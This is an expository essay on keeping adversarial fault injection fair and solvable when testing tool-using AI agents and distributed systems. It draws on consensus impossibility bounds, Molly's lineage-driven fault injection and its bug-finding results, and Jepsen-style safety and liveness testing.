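# Keeping Adversarial Fault Search for AI Agents Fair and Solvable

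## Faults, failure models and the adversary that always wins

Fault injection tests a system by making parts of it fail on purpose and observing how the rest responds. Engineers commonly use it on distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and exchange messages over a network, because these programs have to keep working when a machine stops or a message goes missing. Researchers now also use it on AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a database or a payment service, and reading what comes back. Those tools can time out, disappear, or return something false. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) ran five agents through 120 scenarios with twelve types of fault. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77.

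*ReliabilityBench* (2026) chooses faults at random, with each tool call failing at a rate the experimenters fix beforehand. Random selection takes little compute, but it seldom produces the particular combination of faults that would expose a weakness. The alternative is a search program, usually called an adversary, that looks for faults that make the agent being tested fail.

An adversary rewarded only when the agent fails does best by making success impossible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes this outcome in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. The paper considers a minimax adversary, which generates environments and earns more reward as the agent's score falls. When it builds mazes, it has an incentive to wall off the goal. *Adversarial Environment Generation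 for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes the same incentive for agents that learn to use websites.

We learn nothing about an agent from its failure in a sealed maze, because every other agent would fail there too. The agent can't learn from the episode either, since every attempt fails. The search also stalls, because the adversary already gets its full reward and has no incentive to find subtler faults. One remedy is to limit the faults in advance. Another is to reward the adversary for regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. Both require a precise definition of what the adversary may do and how the agent could have responded.

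### A payment task with twelve calls

Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice. It can fetch the invoice from a live service, A, or an archive, B, and it pays through a gateway, G. It can make up to 12 tool calls, and it succeeds if G has paid the right amount exactly once by the end of the twelfth. When nothing goes wrong, two calls are enough.

Suppose for now that the only possible fault is losing a whole tool permanently from the start. With three tools, there are eight combinations of working and lost tools. The agent can still win in the three where it loses nothing, only A, or only B. In the other five, it loses G or both A and B, and no agent can win. An adversary without limits can therefore always win by removing G alone.

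A *fault* is one thing made to go wrong in the environment, such as a lost message, a tool outage or a false tool result. A *fault set* is all the faults injected in one run, each with its time, such as "A down from call 1 onwards, one timeout at G on call 5". A *failure model* is a stated set of rules for which faults may occur, how many, when and for how long. The *fault budget* is the largest number of faults of a given kind that the failure model allows in one run. A fault set is *admissible* if it obeys the failure model. Molly, the testing tool described in the next section, takes its failure model as a few numbers.

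The case for such rules is old. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), remark that faults that are too frequent or too severe will overwhelm any protocol, so the best one can hope for is to tolerate a prescribed number of expected faults. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant, in *Fault Tolerant Planning* (2004), applied this idea to automated planning. In their model, each action has a normal effect and one or more error effects, one of which occurs if the action fails. The state includes a count of failures, and error effects can occur only while that count is below a limit n. A plan is n-fault tolerant if every execution under those rules reaches the goal. They give the example of a twin-engined aircraft, which can recover from the loss of one engine but perhaps not of two. A plan that withstands every combination of errors often does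 not exist. Domshlak, in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, places the bounded version between the "extreme optimism" of assuming that all actions work and the "extreme pessimism" of assuming that any number may fail.

For the payment task, the fault budget must limit which tools can fail as well as how many. If the adversary can permanently disable any one tool, it can choose G and make the task unwinnable. The budget should therefore match the redundancy, allowing one permanent outage among A and B and none for G. Every fault set allowed under that model leaves a way to win. Jensen and colleagues also found in their experiments that the existence of a fault-tolerant plan was linked to the redundancy of the modelled system.

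### Winning with and without foresight

Jensen and colleagues assume that the planner sees the full state after every action and therefore knows what went wrong. An agent that reads tool replies has no such view, and this splits the notion of a winnable episode in two. (An episode here is one run of the task under one fault set.)

An episode is *solvable with foresight* if someone who knew the faults beforehand could choose a sequence of actions that succeeds. It is *solvable without foresight* if some policy, meaning a rule that picks each action using only what has been observed so far in the episode, succeeds reliably. The tester sets the threshold for "reliably", say 95 runs in 100.

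Once a tool can return something false, an episode can be solvable with foresight but not reliably solvable without it. Suppose A and B both answer promptly, but A returns an invoice for 1,480 euros and B returns the same invoice for 1,840. One of them is wrong, but the documents have the same layout, neither reply carries an error, and no other call helps determine the amount. An agent with foresight knows which reply is false and wins easily. If it is A's, the agent fetches the invoice from B and pays 1,840. An agent without foresight can only guess. If it pays B's amount with probability q, it wins at rate q when A is false and at rate 1 − q when B is false, and the smaller of these rates is at most one half.

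This definition can count an episode as solvable because a policy won it by luck. For example, a policy that always believes B wins every episode in which A is false. A sensible test would require the policy to win the episode in question and every other admissible, winnable episode that gives it the same observations up to the point where it has to commit. In the payment task, the policy commits when it makes the payment. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) illustrates the same distinction with a one-step game with many levels, in which the player sees one observation and then acts. One policy can be optimal in every level if each level has its own observation, but not if two levels share an observation and require different actions.

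An episode is *fair* if its fault set is admissible and it is solvable without foresight within the step limit. Neither condition implies the other. The two contradictory invoices may be admissible under a model that allows one false result, but the episode is still unfair. Three timeouts at A break a model that allows two, but an agent that can use B could still finish the task easily.

The benchmark *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition close to the second half. It injects false statements into tool results and accepts a fault only if some legal sequence of calls would reveal contradicting evidence before the agent first uses the false fact. The calls may use only arguments that the agent could have obtained itself, not information known only to the evaluator. In one case, an airline tool drops a change to a reservation but still returns "status: success". This fault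 qualifies because the agent can expose it by reading the reservation back.

Their condition is weaker than fairness in one respect, since an exposing sequence may exist and yet leave too few calls to finish the job. It also leaves open whether the agent will run that sequence. Among 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false statement and the contradiction surfaced at some point, it surfaced before first use in 17 and only afterwards in 27. He and colleagues want those groups kept apart, because acting against visible evidence is a different error from not having looked. The distinction matters less for fairness, because the check was available in all 44 runs.

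### Classes of failure, from weakest to strongest

A failure model needs a list of the ways components may fail. Distributed computing has a standard list, ordered roughly by how much power each kind of failure gives the adversary.

*Crash-stop* gives the adversary the least freedom. A component works correctly until it halts permanently, so the adversary chooses only which component halts and when. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), call this behaviour fail-stop, but lecture notes from the Australian university UNSW reserve that name for halts that clients can detect. In the payment task, archive B stops answering at call 3 and never recovers.

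Under *crash-recovery*, the component may return, and may crash again. Aguilera, Chen and Toueg (2000), in *Failure detection and consensus in the crash-recovery model*, studied agreement under this assumption, with links that can also lose messages. A tool's return helps the agent, but the tool may have lost its state. According to *Failure detector with consensus protocol*, a patent text on Justia, a crashed process loses everything it held in memory, and saving that state to stable storage is slow and resource-intensive. A login that the agent obtained from A before the restart may therefore no longer work.

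In an *omission* fault, a component keeps running but drops incoming or outgoing messages. Suppose the agent asks G to make a payment and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, or G may have paid and the confirmation was lost. Retrying is right in the first case but pays twice in the second. If G offers a way to look up past payments, the agent can find out which happened with one more call. Otherwise it has no reliable way to win, even though no tool has returned anything false.

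In a *timing* failure, the reply has the right content but arrives outside the agreed interval. This does damage because the agent can't tell, while it waits, whether the tool is slow or dead. If the step limit counts calls, each retry the agent makes before the reply arrives uses up a step.

A *Byzantine* failure, named after the 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, is arbitrary behaviour. The component may return false values, contradict itself, or give different answers to different parties. Malice is one possible cause, but slides from the University of Utah also list software bugs and hardware failures. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes a milder relative in AI agents, "silent corruption", in which a tool returns a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent. Such errors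 matter a good deal in practice, since Mazumder and Lia report that their agents mostly failed by confidently using wrong tool outputs rather than by crashing.

The classes are not perfectly nested. A crash amounts to omitting every message from some moment on, and a Byzantine component can imitate any of the other classes. Crash-recovery fits less neatly into this nesting, because dropping or delaying messages doesn't reproduce the loss of memory.

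A fault's class also doesn't specify how long the fault lasts, which affects what an agent should do. In the test suite of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), retrying after a timeout succeeds half the time, so it is a good policy, but retrying after malformed output wastes calls because it returns the same corruption.

### How many faults are too many

Theorists have worked out exactly how large a budget each class can have in the consensus problem before every possible program fails. In this problem, N processors, up to f of which may be faulty, each start with a value and exchange messages. The correct processors must all eventually decide on the same value, and if they all started with the same value, they must choose that one.

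If up to f of N processors may crash, consensus needs N ≥ 2f + 1. A processor cannot wait for more than N − f answers, because the other f processors may have crashed. If two groups of N − f processors each settle on a value, they may choose different values unless they share a member. Two groups of that size must share at least N − 2f members, so an overlap is guaranteed only when N ≥ 2f + 1. Paxos and Raft, two widely used protocols for keeping copies of a service in sync, work with 2f + 1 replicas, according to the University of Utah slides.

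The threshold applies when messages may be late or lost for a while. If a known limit on delivery time always holds, silence past that limit proves that the sender is faulty, and a protocol can tolerate any number of crashes.

Byzantine faults raise the requirement to N ≥ 3f + 1, and without signatures this holds even when timing is perfect. Lamport and colleagues describe the problem as a commanding general and his lieutenants, some of whom may be traitors. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his. They assume that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. Even so, three generals cannot tolerate one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, in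 which case Lieutenant 1 must attack, or the commander is the traitor and sent them different orders. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things by sending them different orders.

As with the two contradictory invoices, the same observations fit two possible situations that require different actions. Adding a fourth general breaks the tie. The lieutenants tell each other what order they heard, and each follows the majority. A loyal lieutenant who receives the commander's true order from two sources and a false one from a third therefore still follows the true order.

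If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, a traitor can no longer misreport what the commander said, and Lamport and colleagues show that the loyal generals can then cope with any number of traitors. But Dwork and colleagues found that signatures no longer lower the threshold once delivery times are uncertain. The table follows their summary for processors that run at the same speed. It gives the smallest N for which a protocol can tolerate f faults, where f is at least one.

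| Faulty processors may | Delivery limit known and always kept | Delivery limit unknown, or kept only from some unknown time on | No delivery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash for good | any number of faults | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Omit messages | any number of faults | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Act arbitrarily, with signatures | any number of faults | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Act arbitrarily, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

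This determines how many faults a tester can fairly allow the adversary. A cluster of five replicas that has to cope with late messages can be expected to tolerate at most two crashes, so a stall after three doesn't reveal a bug. If the adversary can also make replicas send false messages, the fair budget for five replicas drops to one fault, and a budget of two requires seven replicas.

The numbers change for a tool-using agent, because it is a single reader that doesn't have to reach agreement with other readers. If up to f of its N sources may return a false amount and every honest source answers, the true amount appears at least N − f times, so 2f + 1 sources are enough to give the true amount a majority. A and B are one source short of the three needed when f = 1. A third independent record of the invoice would make the episode with one false amount fair.

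### When a slow reply looks like a dead tool

The last column of the table comes from the impossibility result of Fischer and colleagues, which holds even against a weak adversary. Every message arrives exactly once, no process sends false information, and at most one process may crash. But processes are deterministic, messages can take arbitrarily long, there are no synchronised clocks, and no process can tell whether another has crashed or is merely slow. Under these conditions, every consensus protocol has some run in which it never decides.

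A configuration of the system is *bivalent* if both 0 and 1 are still possible decisions. The proof first shows that any protocol that tolerates one death has a bivalent starting configuration. It then shows that from any bivalent configuration, and for any message waiting for delivery, the adversary can order events so that the message is delivered and the system ends up bivalent. By repeating this step, the adversary can deliver every message and still keep the decision open forever.

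No process crashes in that run, although the adversary is allowed one crash. The possibility of a crash is enough, because the protocol must be able to decide even if any one process has stopped, so it can never safely wait for a slow one. The run is still *admissible*, which Fischer and colleagues define as having at most one faulty process and delivering every message to a working process. Their theorem proves that an adversary can defeat any deterministic protocol while fully obeying a modest failure model. This is a strong reason to check solvability separately from admissibility.

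The result depends on all of its assumptions, and the paper suggests ways around it. A consensus protocol exists if a majority of processes are working at the start and none crashes later. Another option is to require a decision only with probability 1, rather than in every possible run. A third is to make assumptions about timing. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer examined which timing assumptions make consensus possible in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*.

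*Partial synchrony*, from the 1988 paper by Dwork and colleagues, has proved the most useful assumption. In one version, delivery time has a limit, but the protocol's designer does not know it. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, called the *global stabilization time*. Before then, messages may be late or lost. Real networks fit this description reasonably well. According to slides from the University of Toronto, latency is usually predictable but occasionally rises with congestion, retries or a change of route.

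Dwork and colleagues describe the second version as a game with a fixed order of moves. The adversary picks the delivery limit, the designer supplies a protocol, and the adversary then chooses when the limit starts to hold. The protocol must never produce two different decisions, however long that takes, but it does not have to reach a decision until the limit holds. In the simplified model where processors work in rounds, the paper's protocols decide within 4(N + 1) rounds after that point, so the limit only has to hold long enough for the protocol to finish.

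A step limit can break that last condition. Suppose every tool in the payment task returns the same error through call T and the adversary also permanently removes either A or B. An agent that alternates between A and B wins whenever T is 9 or less. In the worst case, it tries the missing source on call 10, fetches the invoice on call 11 and pays on call 12. If T is 10, only two calls remain, which is enough for someone who knows which source survived. The agent can't tell, because A and B have returned identical errors for ten calls, and a wrong choice on call 11 leaves no call for the payment. An adversary that can predict a deterministic agent's choices will remove whichever source the agent tries on call 11, and so win every time without any tool giving a false reply.

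## How lineage-driven fault injection limits its adversary

Lineage-driven fault injection looks for damaging faults by working backwards from a successful run. The *lineage* of a result is the record of the messages and computation steps that led to it. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) introduced the method and Molly, a prototype that applies it to short models of distributed programs.

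Molly first runs the program without faults and traces how it reached the good outcome. The lineage usually contains several *supports*, each a chain of steps that would have produced the outcome on its own. Losing any one message in a chain breaks that support, and an adversary must break every support to prevent the outcome. Molly writes this condition as a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. Each solution is a set of faults that might prevent the good outcome.

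Molly then reruns the program with those faults, because the program may have a fallback that earlier runs didn't trigger. If the outcome fails, Molly has found a counterexample. If the program succeeds some other way, the new run adds supports to break, and the search continues until Molly finds a counterexample or runs out of fault sets.

Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) adapted the method for Netflix. Their paper, *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, equates fault tolerance with redundancy. A program is fault-tolerant if it has enough alternative ways of reaching the outcome to withstand a set of faults defined in advance.

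### Three numbers

Molly's failure model, called a failure specification, consists of three whole numbers, ⟨EOT, EFF, Crashes⟩. All nodes share the same clock, and in each step they exchange messages and update their state. EOT, the end of time, is the last step of the run. EFF, the end of finite failures, is the last step at which messages may be lost. Crashes is the largest number of nodes that may halt permanently.

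The specification ⟨6, 4, 1⟩ therefore means that the program runs for up to six steps, and the adversary may drop messages only at times 1 to 4 and crash at most one node. Setting EFF to 0 rules out message loss and leaves crashes as the only faults.

The adversary can drop any number of messages until the time set by EFF, so a program must tolerate losing every message up to then. Crashes limits how many nodes can halt but not when, so the program must also tolerate a node halting permanently after the network has recovered.

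If the adversary could drop messages up to EOT, it would defeat every non-trivial program by dropping all the messages the program needs. Molly's designers point out that message loss and partitions in real networks are usually temporary. Molly therefore keeps EFF below EOT. The difference is the recovery slack, which is two steps in ⟨6, 4, 1⟩. EFF is much like the global stabilization time of Dwork and colleagues, except that Molly's runs also have a fixed end.

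### How the limits enter the search

Molly's formula uses two kinds of variable. O(a, c, 2) is true if the message that node a sends to node c at time 2 is lost, and C(a, 1) is true if node a crashes at time 1. Suppose c can learn a fact either from a message that b sends at time 1 or from one that a sends at time 2. The adversary has to satisfy

(O(b,c,1) ∨ C(b,1)) ∧ (O(a,c,2) ∨ C(a,1) ∨ C(a,2)).

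The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Every bracket lists the faults that would break one support, and the adversary needs at least one fault from each bracket.

Molly then adds clauses for the failure model, which forbid losing any message sent after EFF, crashing more than the permitted number of nodes, and crashing the same node twice. Suppose losses stop after time 1 and one node may crash. The adversary can no longer drop a's message, so it has to crash a. That uses its only crash, so it has to drop b's message. If the model rules out all message loss, the adversary would need two crashes but has only one. The formula then has no solution, which proves that no admissible fault set can break both supports.

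The limits are part of the formula, so the solver never returns an inadmissible fault set, and Molly doesn't have to run such sets and throw the results away.

Users can set the three numbers by hand, but Molly normally finds EOT and EFF with an automatic sweep. It starts with EFF at 0 and raises EOT until the program produces a correct run in which something happens. Then it raises EFF. If a violation appears, Molly raises EOT again to give the program more time to recover. If EFF reaches EOT − 1 without a violation, Molly raises both by one and continues until the user's time limit runs out. It reports either the smallest settings that produced a counterexample or the largest settings it covered without finding one.

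The extra time after a violation helps avoid mistaking slow recovery for a permanent failure. A program that needs three steps to recover will fail with a recovery slack of two but pass once the sweep adds a step, while a deadlocked program will still fail however many steps the sweep adds.

### A match over reliable broadcast

Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein describe the search as a game between a programmer and an adversary. They first agree on a correctness specification, the program's inputs and a failure model. The programmer then submits a program, and the adversary studies a run of it and picks faults for the next run. If the program violates the specification, the programmer loses the round and may submit a new program. If the adversary runs out of admissible moves, the programmer wins.

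In the paper's example, node A has to broadcast a message to nodes B and C. If any working node has the message, every working node must end up with it. The adversary can drop messages at times 1 and 2 (EFF = 2) and crash one node (Crashes = 1). The runs end at time 4.

The programmer starts with a program in which A sends the message to each node once. B's copy has a single support, the message from A at time 1, so the adversary wins by dropping that message.

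In round two, A sends the message again at every step. This is *redundancy in time*, and it defeats message loss, because A is still sending at time 3, when the adversary can no longer drop anything. But every copy comes from A. The adversary lets C receive the message, drops the one to B at time 1 and then crashes A, so B never gets the message.

The programmer next adds *redundancy in space*, so that every node that has the message sends it to all the others at every step. If A crashes after reaching C, C keeps sending to B after the losses end. No faults the adversary is allowed to inject can make this version fail, and the lineage of the fault-free run is enough to prove it.

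A practical program wouldn't keep sending forever, so in round four each node stops once it has received an acknowledgement. In a fault-free run the acknowledgements arrive promptly and the nodes stop early, so the program appears to have no redundancy in time. The adversary therefore tries dropping A's message to B at time 1, along with either A's message to C at time 1 or C's message to B at time 2. When Molly reruns the program with either pair of messages dropped, the missing acknowledgements cause the nodes to send again, and B still gets the message. Without this rerun, Molly would have reported a bug that doesn't exist. The adversary tries further combinations until no admissible ones remain, and the programmer wins.

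For the last round, the programmer submits a well-known published protocol. A node that receives a message for the first time sends a copy to all the other nodes and then delivers it. Each node relays only once, so the protocol has redundancy in space but not in time. The adversary wins without using its crash by dropping A's message to B at time 1 and C's relayed copies at time 2.

### Runs that pass because nothing happened

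Molly states correctness as an implication: if a *precondition* holds at the end of a run, a *postcondition* must hold too. For the broadcast, the precondition is that some node that hasn't crashed has the message, and the postcondition is that all such nodes have it. A run in which the precondition fails is *vacuously* correct.

This rule prevents one kind of trivial win for the adversary. In round two, the adversary could have crashed A before A sent anything. B would never have received the message, but no working node would have had it either, so the program would not have violated its guarantee. Molly excludes such cases by considering a fault set that removes the postcondition only if it doesn't also remove the precondition.

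A program can exploit the same rule by never delivering anything, which always counts as correct under the broadcast specification. The sweep therefore waits for a run that isn't vacuous before it injects faults. The wording of the precondition also decides which failures count. For example, one variant of the specification ignores the original sender's copy. If A keeps working but all its messages are lost, the program fails under the specification used in the match but passes vacuously under the variant.

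In the payment task, an agent that never pays would satisfy the condition "if the agent pays, it pays the right amount once", so the task requires a correct payment by the end of the twelfth call.

### What a clean result guarantees

Molly's designers claim that the method is sound and complete. *Soundness* means that every counterexample is real, which holds because Molly reports a fault set only after the program fails in a rerun with those faults.

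*Completeness* means that if some admissible fault set can defeat the program, the search will find one. Such a fault set must break every support in the fault-free run, because any intact support would still produce the outcome. It therefore satisfies the formula, so the solver will eventually return it. If the solver runs out of solutions and none has defeated the program, no admissible fault set can.

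The argument is harder for steps that depend on something being absent, such as a retry that happens because no acknowledgement arrived. A fault can then cause an event as well as prevent one. To stay complete, Molly has to treat anything that might have led to the absent fact as a possible cause. It also has a faster mode that ignores absences but can miss bugs.

Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues put "certified" in quotation marks when they describe a clean result. The certification applies only to the given execution bounds and program inputs, which include the number of nodes and the connections between them. It also assumes that the program is deterministic, so that the same faults always lead to the same run. Molly can search for bugs in a protocol that makes random choices but can't certify it.

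### Seven bugs and the runs they took

Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein tested 14 fault-tolerant systems. Molly found critical bugs in seven and certified the other seven up to a bounded depth. For each system with bugs, the table below gives the smallest settings at which Molly found a counterexample, the number of possible fault combinations at those settings, and the number of runs needed by Molly and by a random search (an average over 25 trials).

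| Program | ⟨EOT, EFF, Crashes⟩ | Possible combinations | Random runs | Molly runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, one attempt | ⟨4, 2, 0⟩ | 4,100 | 4 | 2 |
| Broadcast, A retries | ⟨4, 2, 1⟩ | 40,700 | 75 | 3 |
| Classic broadcast | ⟨5, 3, 0⟩ | 262,000 | 116 | 5 |
| Two-phase commit | ⟨5, 0, 1⟩ | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| Two-phase commit with collaborative termination | ⟨8, 0, 1⟩ | 36 | 9 | 3 |
| Three-phase commit | ⟨9, 7, 1⟩ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 41 | 55 |
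| Kafka replication | ⟨6, 4, 1⟩ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1,183 | 38 |

The number of combinations grows quickly with EFF. Three nodes have six one-way links between them, and at EFF = 2 the adversary can drop or keep a message on each link at two different times. That gives 2¹² (4,096) combinations. Raising EFF to 3 gives 2¹⁸ (about 262,000).

The random search used the same failure model and eventually found all of these bugs. On three-phase commit, it needed fewer runs than Molly, 41 compared with 55. The failure model explains part of the speed, because it limits both searches to short runs with few crashes. Tracing lineage made the biggest difference on Kafka, where Molly took under 4 seconds and the random search took 133 seconds.

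These results are weaker evidence that Molly can discover bugs than the phrase "seven critical bugs" suggests. Three of the seven programs are the losing entries from the broadcast match, three are commit protocols whose flaws were already in the literature, and the Kafka bug was also known. The experiment shows that Molly can recover known bugs quickly, which is a reasonable test for a new tool.

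Molly's advantage is clearer for programs without bugs, because a random search can never prove that it has finished. For five of the certified systems, the next table gives the largest settings that the sweep reached in 120 seconds.

| Program | EOT | EFF | Possible combinations | Molly runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, every node repeats | 11 | 10 | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 11 |
| Broadcast with acknowledgements | 8 | 7 | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 673 |
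| Paxos (agreement only) | 7 | 6 | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 173 |
| Bully leader election | 10 | 9 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
| Flux | 22 | 21 | 6.2 × 10⁷⁶ | 187 |

Flux keeps two copies of a data-processing system in sync so that either can take over from the other. The two broadcast programs show how much Molly's search effort depends on what it can observe in a run. In one, every node constantly repeats its message, so the full redundancy is visible in each run and Molly can rule out huge numbers of fault sets at once. The other uses acknowledgements and retries only after a loss, so Molly has to inject losses to see the retries.

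### The Kafka bug

Kafka stores streams of messages and passes them on. It keeps its data on several replicas, one of which acts as leader. A separate service, Zookeeper, maintains a list of the up-to-date replicas. The leader acknowledges a write once every replica on that list has stored it. With three replicas, users can reasonably expect an acknowledged write to survive one crash.

The counterexample begins when the network briefly cuts replicas b and c off from the leader, a, and from Zookeeper. Zookeeper removes b and c from the list, leaving only a. A client sends a write, and a acknowledges it immediately because it has no other replicas to wait for. Then a crashes, and the write is lost. Each part worked as designed, and the bug appears only when a temporary loss of messages comes before a crash.

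Kyle Kingsbury, an engineer who tests databases, had found this bug earlier through experience and intuition. Molly found the same sequence of events automatically, but it analyzed an 18-line model of the protocol rather than Kafka's code. The model reduces Zookeeper to a single node because Molly's designers already suspected that the fault lay at the boundary between Kafka and Zookeeper.

### The same program can pass and fail

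The classic broadcast protocol that lost the last round is correct if nodes can crash but messages always arrive. The programmer's mistake was to use it on a network that loses messages. Molly would pass the protocol with EFF set to 0 and fail it with EFF set to 3, and both results would be correct.

Commit protocols show the same dependence, with worse consequences. They are meant to ensure that several databases either all commit a transaction or all abort it. Molly checked them for two properties. *Agreement* requires that if one agent commits or aborts, all the others do the same. *Termination* requires that every agent reaches a decision once a transaction has started.

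In *two-phase commit*, a coordinator asks the agents to prepare, collects their votes and announces the decision. If it crashes after the votes are in, the agents can't tell what it decided, and they hold their locks while they wait. The *collaborative termination protocol* lets the agents ask each other. This helps if one of them has heard the decision, but if the coordinator crashed before telling anyone, they all remain stuck. Molly found the failure in each protocol with a single crash and no lost messages.

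*Three-phase commit* adds another round of messages and uses timeouts to detect crashed nodes. It avoids the blocking as long as the network stays connected and delivers messages on time. If the adversary can drop messages, agents can mistake a lost message for a crash. In Molly's counterexample, one agent crashes and the coordinator decides to abort. Its messages to the two remaining agents are lost, so they conclude that the coordinator has crashed and commit. The databases now contradict each other, which is arguably worse than waiting.

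A report that three-phase commit "passed" or "failed" means little without the failure model, because neither result carries over to a model that allows different faults.

Whatever its three numbers are, Molly's model excludes Byzantine faults and crash-recovery. Molly also delivers messages in a fixed order without exploring other orders, which keeps the number of runs manageable but misses bugs that depend on timing. Ramasubramanian, Dahlgren and colleagues, in *Growing a protocol*, note that lineage-driven fault injection ignores concurrency and asynchrony, and they cite the result of Fischer and colleagues as a reason this matters.

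Ramasubramanian and colleagues used the method on successive versions of the replication protocol in Elasticsearch, a search and storage system. In one version, a small optimisation made replicas acknowledge a write but ignore its contents if they had already seen its sequence number. If the leading node failed partway through a write, its successor could reuse the number, and some replicas would then discard the new data. The search found this flaw quickly, but found no counterexample for a much more complicated change to the way replicas catch up.

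Their experience also shows that testers can keep the same failure model from one version to the next, but need a new search for each version. Suppose the failure model allows one node to crash, and a program fails whenever its leader crashes. If version 1 picks the lowest-numbered node as leader and version 2 picks the highest-numbered, a saved test that crashes the old leader will pass in version 2 although the bug is still there.

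### Does Molly check that anyone could win?

Molly tests the program it receives and doesn't check whether any program could succeed under the chosen limits. Keeping EFF below EOT and adding time to the sweep after a violation both make an impossible test less likely, but neither rules it out.

When EFF equals EOT − 1, the tightest setting the sweep uses, whether any program can succeed depends on whether the adversary can drop messages sent at time EFF itself. A message in Molly's simulation arrives one step after it is sent, so EOT − 1 is the last useful time to send one. The written definition lets the adversary drop messages up to and including time EFF, so it could stop everything that would ever reach B, and no program could get the message through. Yet Molly certified a seven-line broadcast program, in which every node repeats the message, at EOT = 11 and EFF = 10. The published pseudocode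 seems to explain this, because it allows losses only before EFF, which leaves exactly one safe time to send.

All five programs in the second table had a recovery slack of one step, which is also very little for more demanding protocols. With three processors, the consensus protocols of Dwork and colleagues may need 16 rounds after the network settles. For Paxos, Molly's designers checked only agreement, which even a protocol that never decides anything can satisfy. They acknowledged that Paxos's termination is hard to verify because it depends on timing that their simulation leaves out.

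When Molly certifies a program, that program proves that the specification can be met under those limits. In the broadcast match, the winner of round three shows that the losers of rounds one, two and five faced a solvable task. Three-phase commit shows the same about the task two-phase commit faced when the only faults are crashes. But if every program tried so far has failed, Molly's results don't show whether the programs are bad or the limits allow the adversary too many faults.

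Even a winning program proves little if the specification is weak. A program in which every agent aborts at the start without sending a message would satisfy the two commit properties as stated, because all the agents decide and agree whatever the adversary does. To show that a commit protocol had a fair chance, a tester would need a further requirement, such as that the agents commit when all of them vote yes and nothing fails.

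Later versions of the method for microservices, which are large applications built from many small services that call each other, limit the adversary even less. *FastFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a combination of faults as "valid" if it makes a user's request fail, which in its model means that every alternative path contains a failed call. Earlier tools limited only the number of faults, using a maximum fixed beforehand. Because a maximum that is too low misses real combinations and one that is too high wastes test runs, FastFI adjusts it during the search. This adjustment makes the search more efficient but doesn't check whether the request could still have succeeded.

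Tan and colleagues tested Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop, by making one service call fail at a time while loading three different pages. The page returned a server error in 17 of the 19 cases they list. Most of these calls had no fallback, so an adversary allowed a single fault could win almost every time. The result is still useful to the shop's developers, who can add a fallback and rerun the test. Molly's programmer can also add redundancy between rounds, but an agent with a fixed set of tools is limited to the routes it is given.

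## How other distributed-systems tests restrict, stop and repair faults

Molly writes its limits into a formula and works on short models of programs. Testers who run the real code of a database or a streaming service usually can't do that, and many choose faults at random. To keep their tests winnable, some instead stop the faults before certain checks, some repair part of the system, and some avoid destroying the last good copy of a piece of data. The property a test checks determines which of these it needs.

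### Safety and liveness

A *safety* property states that nothing bad ever happens, and a *liveness* property states that something good eventually happens. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) gives an example of each for a database. The safety example is that two nodes never return different results for the same request, and the liveness example is that every request eventually gets a response. Only the liveness example is conditional on enough nodes being online.

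The condition exists because a node that has lost contact with the others can still avoid giving wrong answers by refusing to answer. A wrong answer is therefore the program's fault even if the adversary drops messages and crashes nodes for the whole run, unless the faults do the damage themselves, such as by wiping every disk that holds a record. Refusing to answer doesn't satisfy a liveness property, though, and an adversary that drops every message can prevent any answer. A fair liveness test therefore has to leave the system a working network and enough working nodes at some point.

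The other difficulty is that a system that hasn't answered yet might still answer later, whereas a safety violation happens at a definite moment and can't be undone. Jesse remarks in *Jesse's Notes from the Antithesis BugBash Conference* that in theory one can evaluate "eventually" only on an infinitely long run. In practice, testers stop the faults, wait for a fixed time and count the system as stuck if it hasn't recovered. This wait serves the same purpose as Molly's gap between EFF and EOT.

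Many distributed systems are meant to run forever, but Alvaro and Tymon point out in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that these systems' interactions with users are mostly finite. A broadcast service may never stop, but each broadcast either reaches the whole group or doesn't, so a tester can check broadcasts one at a time.

In the payment task, "never pay twice" is a safety property, and an agent can satisfy it even when all three tools are down. "Pay the invoice by the twelfth call" is a liveness property with a deadline, so requiring it is fair only if the faults leave the agent a way to pay.

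### Stopping the faults before the check

Jepsen is a framework for testing databases from the outside. Its creator, Kyle Kingsbury, found the Kafka bug described above. Jepsen's tutorial page *Introducing Faults* shows a test of etcd, a data store that keeps copies of its data on several nodes. Clients read and change a single stored value while a component called the *nemesis* injects faults. The nemesis waits five seconds, splits the network into two random halves, waits five more seconds, reconnects them and starts again.

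In one failed run, a client read the value 3 when the only legal value was 4, because etcd let any replica answer from its own copy, which could be out of date. The test passed once the clients used reads that go through consensus. Returning an outdated value violates a safety property, so the tester can count it as a bug whether or not the network was partitioned at the time.

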